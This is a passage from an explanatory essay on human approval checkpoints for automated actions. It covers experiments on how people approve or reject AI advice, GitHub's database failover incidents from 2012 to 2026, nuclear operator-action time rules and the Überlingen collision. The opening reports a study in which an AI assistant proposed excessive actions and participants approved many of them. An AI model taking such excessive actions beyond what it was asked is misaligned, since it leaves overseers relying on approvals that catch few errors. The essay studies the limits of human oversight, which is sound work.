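It isn't clear why they approved so much more. People who strongly objected to a kind of action could ban it and never see the request, which would leave more permissive people to answer. That could explain some of the higher approval rate, but not why more excessive actions went ahead in total. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, although the level of protection differed. Some also changed their minds, approving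 24 of 56 excessive actions of kinds they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without those late recruits. The result for the group that received only doubtful requests is also discouraging. These people knew that the assistant asked only when it was unsure, and seven of their ten requests were excessive, yet they approved almost half of those seven.

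A company that writes "ask the on-call engineer" into its failover policy has made the same choice as most of these participants. It has put off the decision until an incident, which may happen at 3:30 in the morning. A rule that forbids failover whenever the standby is more than a minute behind would settle at least some cases in advance, but the company would have to accept that the rule will sometimes keep the shop offline when a failover would have been worth the lost orders.

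### Experts who receive wrong advice

Expertise gives only partial protection against a wrong recommendation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI program's estimate on the screen. The program was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, the experts judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

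Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells in a sample as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for one method of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the program (about 7%), an expert who had been right without it moved to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. The 7% doesn't show how often experts failed to catch wrong advice, because the 560 judgements include all the cases in which the program was right.

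In another 29 judgements, correct advice fixed an expert's mistake. So when experts changed their yes-or-no answer to agree with the program, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The program still made their estimates more accurate on average, cutting the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown. Approvers give only yes-or-no answers, and a tool can improve many estimates slightly without improving those answers.

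Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the program, because an expert's estimate could easily change from 27% to 23% in two weeks, and no comparison group repeated the task unaided. But other research suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. Loft (2023) found in *Automated decision aids* that people doing an air traffic control task made more errors with an incorrect aid than with no aid. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which faulty decision aids raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

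The countdown made no difference to how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, which happened in 19 of 280 cases both with and without it. But the experts relied more on the program under the countdown. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The overturned estimates also ended up further from the truth, by an average of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. This difference is less certain than the rise in reliance because it is based on only 19 varied cases in each condition.

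Experts relied on the program less if they had more experience or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. But those who felt more confident while using it tended to rely on it more. If engineers behave the same way, an approver who feels sure after reading the software's recommendation may only be agreeing with it.

### Does haste make people follow the software?

Other experiments disagree about whether people under time pressure rely more on automation. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (Rice and other colleagues, 2008) had already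 reported greater reliance under severe time pressure.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives by moving a small viewing window over each image. Some had five seconds per bag and others had ten. For half of the bags, an automated aid that was right 85% of the time showed its verdict as a red or green signal. People with five seconds did worse, but they didn't rely on the aid any more than people with ten. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey (2022) as evidence that people can even rely on automation less when time is short.

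Rieger and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differed from Rice's. The earlier experiments used much harsher time limits, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid. The luggage task was also fairly easy, and participants were more accurate without the aid than with it, so they had good reason not to rely on it. By this account, time pressure increases reliance when people can't finish their own check and the automation seems better than they are.

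A database failover may meet both conditions. The engineer has minutes instead of seconds, but diagnosing a database takes far longer than finding a knife in a suitcase, and the software has probably been right every time the engineer has seen it. The pathologists' task was also hard, and having only ten seconds increased their reliance on automation. In an experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people planning missile strikes also used automation more often under time pressure, but the way they approached the problem did not clearly change.

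Relying more on an aid isn't always a mistake. Rice's hurried participants did better with a reliable aid because they followed more of its good advice. That supports giving people an aid, but not requiring a person to approve changes. If the software is so reliable that the approver should always agree, the company can let it act without waiting for approval.

Haste can lower the catch rate even when reliance stays the same. In the luggage experiment, people with ten seconds missed about 6% of the weapons, and people with five seconds missed about 16%. The hurried group looked at less of a safe bag before calling it safe. They also needed more evidence before reporting a threat, the same change in criterion that makes an approver lean towards yes. Some of the misses may have been unfinished searches, because running out of time counted as reporting no threat, much as silence counts as consent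 in a veto window.

### Closer to an incident

None of these experiments tested on-call experts during a real incident. *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) came closer by testing 40 military aircrew in a virtual-reality cockpit. During a 15-minute low-level flight, they received ten proposals from simulated drones. Each proposal described where a target lay in relation to a landmark, and the crew had up to ten seconds to decide whether the description matched the picture. Half the descriptions were wrong.

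On the first flight, crew members with military training and the power to reject the drones' proposals made the wrong decision about half the time. This was no better than chance, so their review at first added nothing. Eighteen of them then practised the judgement for 45 minutes at an ordinary computer. The next day their error rate was 25%, compared with 43% for the 22 who hadn't practised. The participants were 24 years old on average and the task was unfamiliar to them, so experienced engineers might do better at the start. Hurault and colleagues also give no error rates for the practice session, when the crew judged proposals without flying, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from doing both at once.

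Published catch rates run from about 5% to 60%, depending on who was approving and what they saw, so a company can't use them to tell how often its own engineers would catch a wrong change. It could test them by planting wrong proposals, but a small team would take a long time to produce a precise estimate. If six engineers each judged five planted failovers and together refused half, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. That range would be narrow enough to distinguish the engineers' catch rate from that of Anthropic's testers, but too wide to work out the best length of wait.

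The planted proposals would also change what the company was measuring. Suppose it normally gets one genuine failover proposal a month and adds one planted proposal a month. Collecting thirty results would take two and a half years, and about half of the proposals the engineers saw would be wrong, instead of one in twenty. The engineers would soon learn to expect mistakes, and would probably catch more of them than they would after a year of harmless proposals.

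## Database failover at GitHub: removing and restoring the human decision

In 2012 GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, moved the decision to fail over a database from software to people. By 2016 software was making the decision again. The company published accounts of what went wrong under each arrangement, so the same decision can be studied in real incidents instead of through planted errors.

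### Two days in September 2012

In August 2012 GitHub replaced an ageing pair of database servers with a cluster of three. One server, the main database, accepted changes to the data, and the other two kept copies. Software checked the main database's health and could move its role to another server.

On Monday 10 September, GitHub's engineers changed the database's structure, which put more load on it than they had seen during similar changes. *GitHub availability this week* explains that the main database became so busy that it failed its health checks. The failover software treated it as broken, stopped it, and moved its role to a second server. That server had not yet loaded the most-used data into memory, so it was slow and soon failed the same checks, and the software moved the role back. An engineer then put the cluster into maintenance mode, which turns off health checks and automatic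 failover, and the site slowly recovered.

Nobody had considered that maintenance mode would also stop the software from setting which server the standby copied from after a failover. The standby's data went stale, and on Tuesday morning a developer noticed wrong results. The engineer decided the best fix was to turn the automation back on and let it repair the standby. During the attempt, the cluster software crashed and the servers split into two groups that rejected most of each other's messages. At 8:19 a.m. the third server, which was alone in its group and had the stale data, became the main database. Staff realised this and cut its power at 8:26, which took the whole site down.

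For those seven minutes, the stale database gave new records identification numbers that didn't match those in GitHub's other data stores. As a result, outsiders could reach 16 private repositories, the folders that hold a project's code. Over the two days, the site was down for 1 hour and 46 minutes and badly slowed for another hour.

### Would any operator have refused?

GitHub wrote that if anyone had asked a member of its operations team about these failovers, "the answer would have been a resounding no". It changed the configuration so that only a member of that team could start a failover of the main database.

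But nobody did ask, and GitHub made the claim after it knew how each failover had turned out. The claim is most convincing for Tuesday, because staff had already worked out that the third server was stale. For Monday's first failover, it depends on what the person on call knew. Someone who knew about the work on the database could have guessed that load was the problem and that an unprepared server would cope no better, but someone who saw only a main database failing its checks might have thought the machine was dying. The claim is least certain for Monday's second failover, because going back to the original server could easily have looked sensible while the new one was struggling.

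The claim also covers only failovers that went wrong. It implies that people would have rejected all of them, based on imagined answers, and gives no information about how often they would have rejected failovers that should have gone ahead.

GitHub's staff had misjudged a standby before. GitHub's *Postmortem of last week's fileserver failure* (2010) reports that they had taken a misbehaving fileserver out of use, but memory tests found no fault. They put it back as a standby because they worried about leaving its partner without one. When load on the partner rose, the system failed over to that machine, and its faulty hardware corrupted users' files. A person asked to approve the failover would probably have seen the same clean test results and approved it.

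### The dispute over manual failover

Database specialists argued about GitHub's decision over the following days. Robert Treat, whose firm OmniTI advised companies on databases, supported it in zillablog's *Shoot the Automated Failure in the Head*. He wanted a person to decide whether to fail over and a script to do as much of the rest as possible, so that the change, once chosen, would be quick and correct. He also wanted a person to confirm that everything was back to normal before another failover could happen. That rule alone would have stopped Monday's move back to the first server.

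Robert Hodges, who worked on a commercial failover product called Tungsten, defended automation in Planet MySQL's *Automated Database Failover Is Weird but not Evil*. He was replying to Baron Schwartz, not to Treat, but on the same question. Hodges wrote that people "are not at their best when woken up at 3:30am", which experiments on sleep inertia also suggest. He added that people go on holiday, their phones run out of power, and inexperienced people can make devastating mistakes.

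Hodges instead wanted the software to fail over only when the database was truly dead, and thought the best single test was whether it still accepted a network connection. More demanding tests, such as running a query, tend to fail when a database is merely busy. Under this rule, GitHub's overloaded database would probably have kept its role on Monday without anyone being woken.

Peter Zaitsev of Percona, a database support company, pointed out a drawback of this rule. A failing disk can slow a server without stopping it, and failover is then a very good repair, which it isn't when a bad query is the cause. Software has great difficulty distinguishing the two causes. An engineer who knows that a colleague has just released a new query may find it easy, so the context argument for a checkpoint works well here.

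Zaitsev also calculated when waiting for a person saves time. Suppose a person takes 15 minutes to assess the problem and start the failover, while automation acts at once but a bad failover takes two hours to clean up. Waiting then saves time on average if more than one in eight automated failovers would go wrong. This assumes the person never errs. If the person catches only half of the bad failovers, the threshold rises to one in four.

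Zaitsev wouldn't trust failover software to fail less than one time in eight until it had handled about ten real incidents. Ten incidents is still a weak test, because software that fails one time in eight has about a 26% chance of handling all ten correctly. A well-hosted database fails less than once a year, so a company with only one might need more than a decade to see ten incidents, and would have replaced much of the system by then. Zaitsev therefore recommended automatic failover mainly for large operations.

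Shlomi Noach, who later worked on failover at GitHub, drew nearly the opposite conclusion about company size. He was commenting on *Handling Database Failover at Craigslist* (Zawodny, 2012), which described how the classified-advertising site relied on people to start failovers and accepted 10 to 20 minutes in which users could read but not post. Noach called this a privilege of larger companies, which can keep experienced staff on shift. In the earlier formula, Zaitsev was concerned with *p*, the chance that the software is wrong, and Noach with *t*, the time a person takes. A large company has the advantage on both, since a small one often has too few incidents to measure how reliable its software is and nobody awake to start the failover instead.

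Henrik Ingo reviewed the exchange in *Failover is evil* on openlife.cc and sided with the manual camp, because real failures are rare and false alarms are common. If false alarms outnumber real failures, more than half of automatic failovers are wrong, which is far above Zaitsev's threshold. Hodges thought the manual camp was judging automatic failover by poor products. Neither had measurements, so they were left disagreeing about how often well-built software would be wrong.

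Hodges also gave some support to manual recovery in *Database Failure Is Not the Biggest Availability Problem* (Scale-Out Blog, 2012), calculating that one failure a year with an hour's manual recovery averages only five minutes of downtime a month. A company that closes its database for an hour of maintenance each month has 12 times as much downtime.

*Automating master failover is possible but needs care* (Matsunobu, 2012) contains the warning that later proved most relevant to GitHub. Matsunobu had created a failover tool and had no objection to automating failover when a single server failed. But if a whole data centre became unreachable, software could neither check whether the main database was still running nor shut it down. In that case, Matsunobu wanted immediate alerts and a manual failover.

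### How software got the decision back

GitHub's new rule applied to its main database, but its fileservers continued to fail over automatically. GitHub's *Downtime last Saturday* (2012) reports that work on a network switch on 22 December 2012 froze traffic between many servers for about 90 seconds. Fileservers worked in pairs, and many standbys lost contact with their partners, tried to cut the partners' power, and took over. When the network returned, both machines in a number of pairs were trying to act as the active server, and they shut each other down. Recovery took more than five hours. GitHub decided to suspend automatic failover of its fileservers before any future change to the switches, however small.

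By 2016, software was again deciding when to fail over GitHub's databases. *Orchestrator at GitHub* explains that waking a person to repair a failed main database would take longer than GitHub's availability goals allowed. GitHub expected Orchestrator, its failover tool, to detect a failure and recover within 30 seconds.

A simple monitor declares a database down after a set number of failed attempts to reach it. A low limit causes needless failovers during brief network faults, while a high one prolongs every real outage. To avoid false alarms, Orchestrator also checked whether the copies were still receiving changes from the main database. If they were, it treated the main database as working, even if Orchestrator itself couldn't reach it. It failed over only when the copies had lost contact too. GitHub tested these judgements for months before letting the tool act on them.

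Other safeguards resembled what the specialists had proposed in 2012. After one failover, Orchestrator could not start another on the same cluster for a set time, such as 30 minutes, unless a person allowed it. It also paged people during the failover. GitHub had moved from having people approve a failover beforehand to having them check the decision afterwards.

In June 2018, GitHub reported in *MySQL High Availability at GitHub* (GitHub, 2018) that most failovers caused 10 to 13 seconds of outage and the worst about 25, and that it had seen no premature failovers. If the data centre holding the main database lost contact with all the others, Orchestrator's machines outside it would form a majority and move the main database to one of their own sites. GitHub acknowledged that applications inside the isolated centre could keep writing to the old database, leaving two databases with different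 changes, and said it was working on a remedy.

### Forty-three seconds in October 2018

At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, routine work to replace failing optical equipment disconnected GitHub's main East Coast data centre from the company's network hub for 43 seconds. Orchestrator's machines on the West Coast and in a public cloud formed a majority and began moving the main databases to the West Coast. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications started writing to the databases there.

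The East Coast databases held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West. One of the busiest clusters had 954 of them. Each coast now had data that the other lacked, so engineers could not safely switch back. Staying on the West Coast databases was also a problem, because applications on the East Coast were too slow when every change had to cross the country. GitHub chose to protect the data and restored databases from backups. Its service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

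Requiring several observers to agree failed as a safeguard because one broken link cut them all off from the databases. Similarly, sunlight on one patch of cloud caused all five of Petrov's missile warnings. In 2016, GitHub had reasoned that it didn't matter whether an unreachable database was dead or only cut off, because it wasn't doing its job either way. But in 2018, the unreachable databases had accepted changes that never reached the other side of the broken link, which made replacing them dangerous.

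The first alerts also came too late. They arrived at 22:54, when the databases on each coast already had changes that the other lacked. If an engineer had understood the problem at once and stopped the West Coast databases, GitHub would have had only a minute or two of changes to reconcile. By the time it settled on a plan, more than 30 minutes of changes had accumulated.

### What an approver could have seen

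If Orchestrator had sent an engineer an approval request before moving anything, the evidence from outside the data centre during the first minute would have shown that everything inside had stopped responding. A power failure would have produced the same evidence.

The engineer might have known that people were working on the network at that moment, which made a short interruption much more likely than a disaster, and that the applications would not work properly with a database on the far side of the country. The tool used neither fact. It's unclear how many engineers knew about the problem with the applications. Four months before the outage, GitHub had presented failover between data centres as a strength of its design, and afterwards it wrote that it had never seen an internal network break of this size. An engineer who trusted the published design could reasonably have approved the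 failover.

Responders took until 23:02, ten minutes after the break, to establish that the arrangement of the databases had changed. An approver might have needed less time, because an approval request would have named the change, whereas the responders had to infer an unexpected change from a large number of alerts. Still, the delay suggests that the new arrangement was unfamiliar to the people who would have had to judge it.

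In practice an approver would probably have had an easier decision. An engineer who took five minutes to respond would have opened the request at 22:57, about four minutes after the connection returned, and found the East Coast databases working. Almost anyone would then have rejected the request. A human checkpoint would therefore probably have prevented the outage, mainly because people take time to respond. The engineer would not have needed special knowledge of databases or had to judge what an unresponsive data centre meant.

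### Would a longer timer have been enough?

If GitHub needed a slower failover, software could have provided the delay. Software that waited one minute and checked again would have found the databases reachable and cancelled the failover. Without the second check, the delayed failover would have caused the same trouble a minute later.

In a real failure, a one-minute wait would have lengthened GitHub's typical outage from 10–13 seconds to 70–73 seconds, exceeding its 30-second target every time. The table compares this delay with waiting for a person, using an invented figure of 20 real database failures a year. The last column shows how long it would take for the added waiting to total 1,451 minutes, the length of the 2018 incident.

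| What happens before a failover | Added outage per real failure | Added outage per year | Years to reach 1,451 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute timer with a second check | 1 minute | 20 minutes | 73 |
| Person who responds in 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 100 minutes | 15 |
| Person who responds in 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 300 minutes | 5 |

By this measure, the timer is worthwhile even if such an incident happens only once in several decades. Waiting 15 minutes for a human response is worthwhile only if one happens at least every five years. The comparison is rough, because much of GitHub still worked during the 24 hours, while a cluster with no main database cannot accept changes. However, a single cluster's failure affects only part of the site.

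GitHub could have made the wait even less disruptive by applying it only when a whole data centre stopped responding. Recovery from ordinary failures, where one server fails and another nearby takes over, would still have taken 10 to 13 seconds.

But one minute would have been enough only for this break. The network freeze of December 2012 lasted about 90 seconds. If the 2018 connection had stayed down for ten minutes, Orchestrator would have moved the databases across the country when the timer ran out, and the applications would have been just as slow. A timer also does little about sustained overload, the problem in September 2012, when a second check might well have failed like the first. A person could have done better than a timer in the longer 2018 outage by knowing that the applications could not use a distant database, and in September 2012 by knowing that the load came from the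 engineers' own work.

In 2012, GitHub had also decided on a simpler precaution, suspending fileserver failover during network changes. Doing the same for the databases would have prevented the 2018 failover, which planned network work set off. A person would have had to handle any real failure during the work. Someone would also have had to turn the automation back on safely, the step at which GitHub's troubles began on that Tuesday in September 2012.

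### What GitHub changed

The first technical remedy in GitHub's report was to configure Orchestrator "to prevent the promotion of database primaries across regional boundaries", rather than to require human approval or add a delay. Promotion means making a copy of a database the primary, or main, one. Orchestrator could still replace a failed primary with another database in the same region, which GitHub considered generally safe. InfoQ (2018) described the remedy the same way.

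Some later retellings say GitHub added human approval and a longer wait before failover, but GitHub's report mentions neither. *43-Second Partition* says GitHub required manual approval for promotion across regions and made Orchestrator wait longer before acting. *43 seconds, two primaries* likewise describes longer detection periods and a new rule that people must start any failover between regions.

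With an approval step, the tool would still propose moving the databases across the country, and a tired engineer could still approve it. With the bar, engineers receive no such request. They may still be able to move the databases by hand, but someone would have to think of it and have a reason. However, if the East Coast data centre is destroyed, its main databases stay unavailable until people act.

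The ban also works however long a network break lasts, because it prevents the change that the applications couldn't support. GitHub wrote more generally that "tighter operational controls or improved response times are insufficient safeguards" for a system as complicated as its own. It planned to cause failures deliberately so that it could find such problems before they affected users, and to redesign the site so that users wouldn't notice the loss of a whole data centre.

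In *Analyzing the GitHub outage*, Ayende called the flaw in the old design "glaringly obvious" but admitted having the benefit of hindsight. Ayende also promoted a competing database in the article. Matsunobu deserves more credit for advising against automatic failover of an unreachable data centre six years before the outage.

### Failover problems in 2026

GitHub's recent failures have had more to do with how failovers work than with who decides on them. On 5 March 2026, software triggered a failover of a data store that organises jobs for GitHub Actions, which runs automated tasks for programmers. In *Addressing GitHub's recent availability issues*, GitHub wrote that the failover went as expected, but a hidden configuration fault left no server able to accept changes, and engineers had to repair it by hand. An approver who didn't know about the fault would have had no reason to refuse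 the failover. GitHub (2026) also reported that a failover a few weeks earlier had connected Dependabot, a tool that suggests software updates, to a database it could only read, so the tool failed to create 10% of its proposed changes over almost three days.

Similar trouble occurred when people made the decision. GitHub's (2026) availability report for August describes an incident on 20 August in which engineers decided to move a database out of a failing region. A storage setting stopped the move from taking effect, so they had to force the region offline. Treat's division of labour, in which a person decides and a script carries out the failover, depends on the script working. Zawodny had written a script to help with failovers at Craigslist but had never used it in a real one, and he wondered whether a hidden bug might turn 20 minutes of trouble into many hours.

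One explanation, from Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on GitHub CTO's post on availability* (2026), is that a failover puts a system into a state it seldom runs in, so faults that never show up in normal operation can appear all at once. The article therefore recommends giving responders more manual controls alongside any new automation. GitHub concluded that it needed to rehearse failovers more rigorously on its live systems.

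On 26 August 2026, heavy load overwhelmed one of GitHub's main databases, much as it had in September 2012. Engineers moved the database's role to a copy, which helped briefly, but jobs kept failing until they reduced the incoming work. The database and circumstances were different from those in 2012, and even brief relief may have justified the attempt. Still, the engineers chose to fail over an overloaded database, which GitHub had been sure in 2012 that any of its operators would refuse to do.

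## Systems that act first and leave people out of the first minutes

GitHub was able to consider handing failover back to people because a slow decision mostly makes an outage longer. In a reactor or a diving aircraft, a slow decision may come too late to help, so engineers in those fields often let the machine act first. They have also set rules for when a person may intervene.

### The 30-minute rule

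Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a nuclear plant's safety systems to start automatically if a fault could become dangerous within about 30 minutes, and to keep the plant within its limits without help from the operators. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), ONR's guide for inspectors who assess designs, gives a reason much like the haste argument for checkpoints. Operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress, have many alarms to deal with, and don't yet know what is happening. The risk falls as they get time to think. A checkpoint addresses this problem by holding the automation back, while the 30-minute rule lets the automation act so that the plant doesn't depend on the operators.

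Designers count time from when the control room receives the signal that a safety system is needed. Suppose analysts estimate that a crew will need 20 minutes to diagnose the fault and get ready to act, then five minutes to carry out the action. The designer can't count on the crew starting before 30 minutes, so the action counts as finished at 35. If the cooling water runs out at 32 minutes, the design fails, even though the crew would probably have refilled the tank at 25. The designer then needs a larger tank or an automatic refill. If the crew would need 40 minutes to get ready, the designer must use 40 instead of 30.

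ONR's figure is a design principle, meant to make companies build safety systems big enough to cope without operators for a while. ONR acknowledges that it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would differ for every fault and plant. Western European regulators use the same 30 minutes but count from the start of the fault, which can leave operators slightly less time if the alarm comes late.

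Operators may start a safety system before the automation does if they see the need, and they may step in if a system fails to work properly. But they should not be able to switch off or turn down a working system while the signals that trigger it are still present, as the operators at Three Mile Island did within five minutes.

The rule has exceptions. Older plants may rely on operators acting earlier if their owners can show why automation isn't reasonably practicable, and if the operators have unmistakable alarms, simple actions to take, feedback and regular training. The rule also doesn't apply to severe accidents beyond those the plant was designed for. Analysts use realistic times for these accidents, but ONR wants inspectors to treat claims of quick action with considerable caution.

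ONR gives a crane driver as an example of someone who may be trusted to act sooner. The driver is already controlling the load, can recognise the few possible faults, and always responds by stopping the crane. An on-call engineer who has just opened a laptop has none of these advantages. The same conditions that make the driver reliable would also make the job fairly easy to automate.

### The American standard and its missing evidence

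American designers long used a "ten-minute rule", but Bott and Haas report in *Safety Related Operator Action* that they found no written basis for it. A group at the American Nuclear Society (ANS) began turning the rule into a standard in 1973. The regulator at the time objected to the first draft and suggested much longer margins, such as an hour. A 1976 draft allowed 10 minutes for the mildest and most frequent class of accident and 20 minutes for the two more serious classes. The drafters recognised that they had no data to justify these values but thought designers needed something consistent to work with.

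Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, then put 24 groups of operators through ten exercises in a control-room simulator. Most responses came within the draft's time limits. The draft set its margins by the severity of the event, but response times had no systematic relation to severity. Limited data also suggested that operators left out more than 5% of required actions, so a crew could respond in time and still not do everything required.

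The society published the standard as ANSI/ANS-58.8 in 1984 and revised it in 1994. A designer relying on an operator must allow a minimum time for diagnosis, then at least a minute for each manipulation, such as opening a valve. If the total exceeds the time available, the action has to be automatic. These minimums are for design, and according to GlobalSpec's summary of the 1994 edition, they should not be used as the actual times in procedures or training.

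In 1995 NRC staff proposed to endorse the standard, but their independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, refused to support this. In *Proposed Final Regulatory Guide 1.164* (1995), the committee wrote that it had found "no technical basis" for the minimum times in the material it received, and that comparisons with simulator exercises did not show the times to be suitably conservative. Three members added that the staff had relied partly on experiments that had not been independently peer reviewed and whose data the staff had never seen.

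The committee later put its objection more mildly. In ACRS's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), it recalled that the technical basis "was not available for review", which allows that one may have existed. It asked to see the staff's evaluation before any endorsement. The NRC closed the underlying safety issue that year without new requirements, reasoning that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with it.

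Meanwhile the NRC had been using the 1984 edition to review plants' requests to replace automatic actions with manual ones. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) shows how weak the evidence in such requests could be. The Salem 2 plant in New Jersey changed how operators would switch its emergency pumps to a new source of water after a small pipe break, leaving them 11.3 minutes in total. In the hardest case, a valve would fail to close automatically. The plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, so the crews had never tried the procedure under those conditions.

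An industry white paper that the NRC (2008) annotated lists several manual actions that plants had permission to rely on in under 15 minutes, including shutting down the reactor by hand in some accidents. One reviewer wrote beside that figure, "Less than 15 minutes from what?" Another thought it unrealistic to assume almost no time for diagnosis when a failure sets off a cascade of alarms. The current edition of ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers methods for calculating and validating the time an action needs. This is the right focus, because a time measured with a plant's own crews is better evidence than a round number such as 15 minutes.

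The dispute doesn't undermine the case for automating the first response. In its original assessment, NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. These figures were very uncertain. But even if the early figure for operators were ten times too high, automation would still fail only a tenth as often when a pump had to be started.

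### How analysts estimate operator error

Estimates like these come from human reliability analysis. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC. It starts with a base error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis, meaning any thinking or deciding, and 0.001 for a simple action such as pressing a button. The analyst multiplies each base rate by factors for eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the quality of instruments and controls, fitness for duty, and how well the organisation works. A factor of 1 means that a condition has no important effect.

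Suppose a backup cooling pump fails to start automatically, so the operators have to notice, work out what to do, and start it by hand. The threat to the plant puts them under high stress (a factor of 2). They have just enough time to diagnose the problem (a factor of 10) and ordinary time to act. All other conditions are normal.

Diagnosis: 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2

Action: 0.001 × 1 × 2 = 0.002

The total is 0.202, or about one failure in five. Nearly all of it comes from the diagnosis, and the result depends heavily on time:

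| Time for diagnosis | Factor | Diagnosis error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely adequate | 10 | 0.2 | 0.202 |
| Normal | 1 | 0.02 | 0.022 |
| Up to twice normal, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| More than twice normal, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0022 |

High stress only doubles the error rate, while going from barely enough time to a comfortable margin cuts it about fiftyfold. If that is even roughly right, designers can help operators more by giving them time than by calming them down. These figures also give the 30-minute rule some support, but not independently, because the method's definitions use the same half-hour.

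Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, warn analysts not to penalise both lack of time and stress when the crew is stressed only because time is short, since that counts one problem twice. They also suggest that poorer thinking in the early hours can justify a rating of "degraded fitness", even for people used to night shifts. That rating multiplies the estimated probability of a diagnosis error by 5. Under high stress but with normal time, the estimate would rise from 2% to 10%. A software engineer woken at home may do worse, since the base rates are meant for trained crews already in a control room.

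The arithmetic can also give strange results. Misleading instruments have a factor of 50, so with normal time and high stress the diagnosis error is 0.01 × 2 × 50 = 1, which is certain failure. If the crew then has barely enough time as well, multiplying by another 10 would give an impossible probability of 10. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable conditions. With base rate *b* and combined factor *F*, it is

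error = b·F / (b·(F − 1) + 1)

Here *F* is 1,000, so the estimate is 10/10.99, or 0.91. By this estimate, the crew is more likely to succeed with less time, which is implausible. The figures help show which conditions matter, but the second digit is unreliable.

### Do the estimates match what crews do?

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) compared the predictions of several human reliability analysis (HRA) methods with the performance of fourteen licensed crews in a research simulator in Norway. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that the predictions were too low in one scenario and too high in another, with a spread of nearly three orders of magnitude. The results also depended heavily on the analysts' knowledge and experience, because the methods left them too much to interpret. According to the NRC, a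 follow-up study with an American plant simulator reached broadly similar conclusions.

Simulator experiments can't verify the smallest estimated failure rates. If 14 crews all succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 19%, so the experiment can't distinguish the 2.2% in the second row of the table from the 0.4% in the third. It can show that a task analysts considered easy is hard, which is probably more useful. A company that wants to use SPAR-H for its on-call engineers should also watch some of them try the task.

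### The collision over Überlingen

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners uses radio signals from nearby aircraft to estimate when they will pass. It issues an instruction to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before a possible collision. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots normally have to fly the manoeuvre themselves, so they are still approvers, but the design assumes that they begin within about five seconds.

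Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the radar display's visual conflict warning, and the main telephone system was out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to ring Zurich, but couldn't get through.

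The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who couldn't see the TCAS instructions, repeated his order. Both aircraft descended and collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board, including 52 children.

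The Tupolev's crew had to choose between the controller's instruction and TCAS's with very little information about either. They had no way of knowing that TCAS had told the other aircraft to descend. In their 2004 report, Germany's air accident investigators blamed the controller's late reaction and the crew's decision to keep descending, as well as the incomplete and partly contradictory rules on using TCAS. The Tupolev's operating manual described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, so the crew could reasonably have read it as telling them to follow the controller.

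If both crews had followed TCAS, the planes would almost certainly have missed each other. They would probably also have missed if neither crew had followed it, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev passed about 1,100 feet below. They collided because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller. A human override that looks harmless locally can therefore be dangerous when another part of the system depends on the automated response. Something similar can happen if one team's software starts moving work to a standby while another team's engineer decides to keep the old machine running.

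In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's mistaken order to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

### How often pilots comply

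Pilots often comply only partly or not at all. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm (2007) reported in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* that, in radar data from the Boston area, pilots responded as promptly and strongly as the system's designers had assumed in only 13% of the cases analysed. In 63%, they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they moved in the opposite direction to the instruction.

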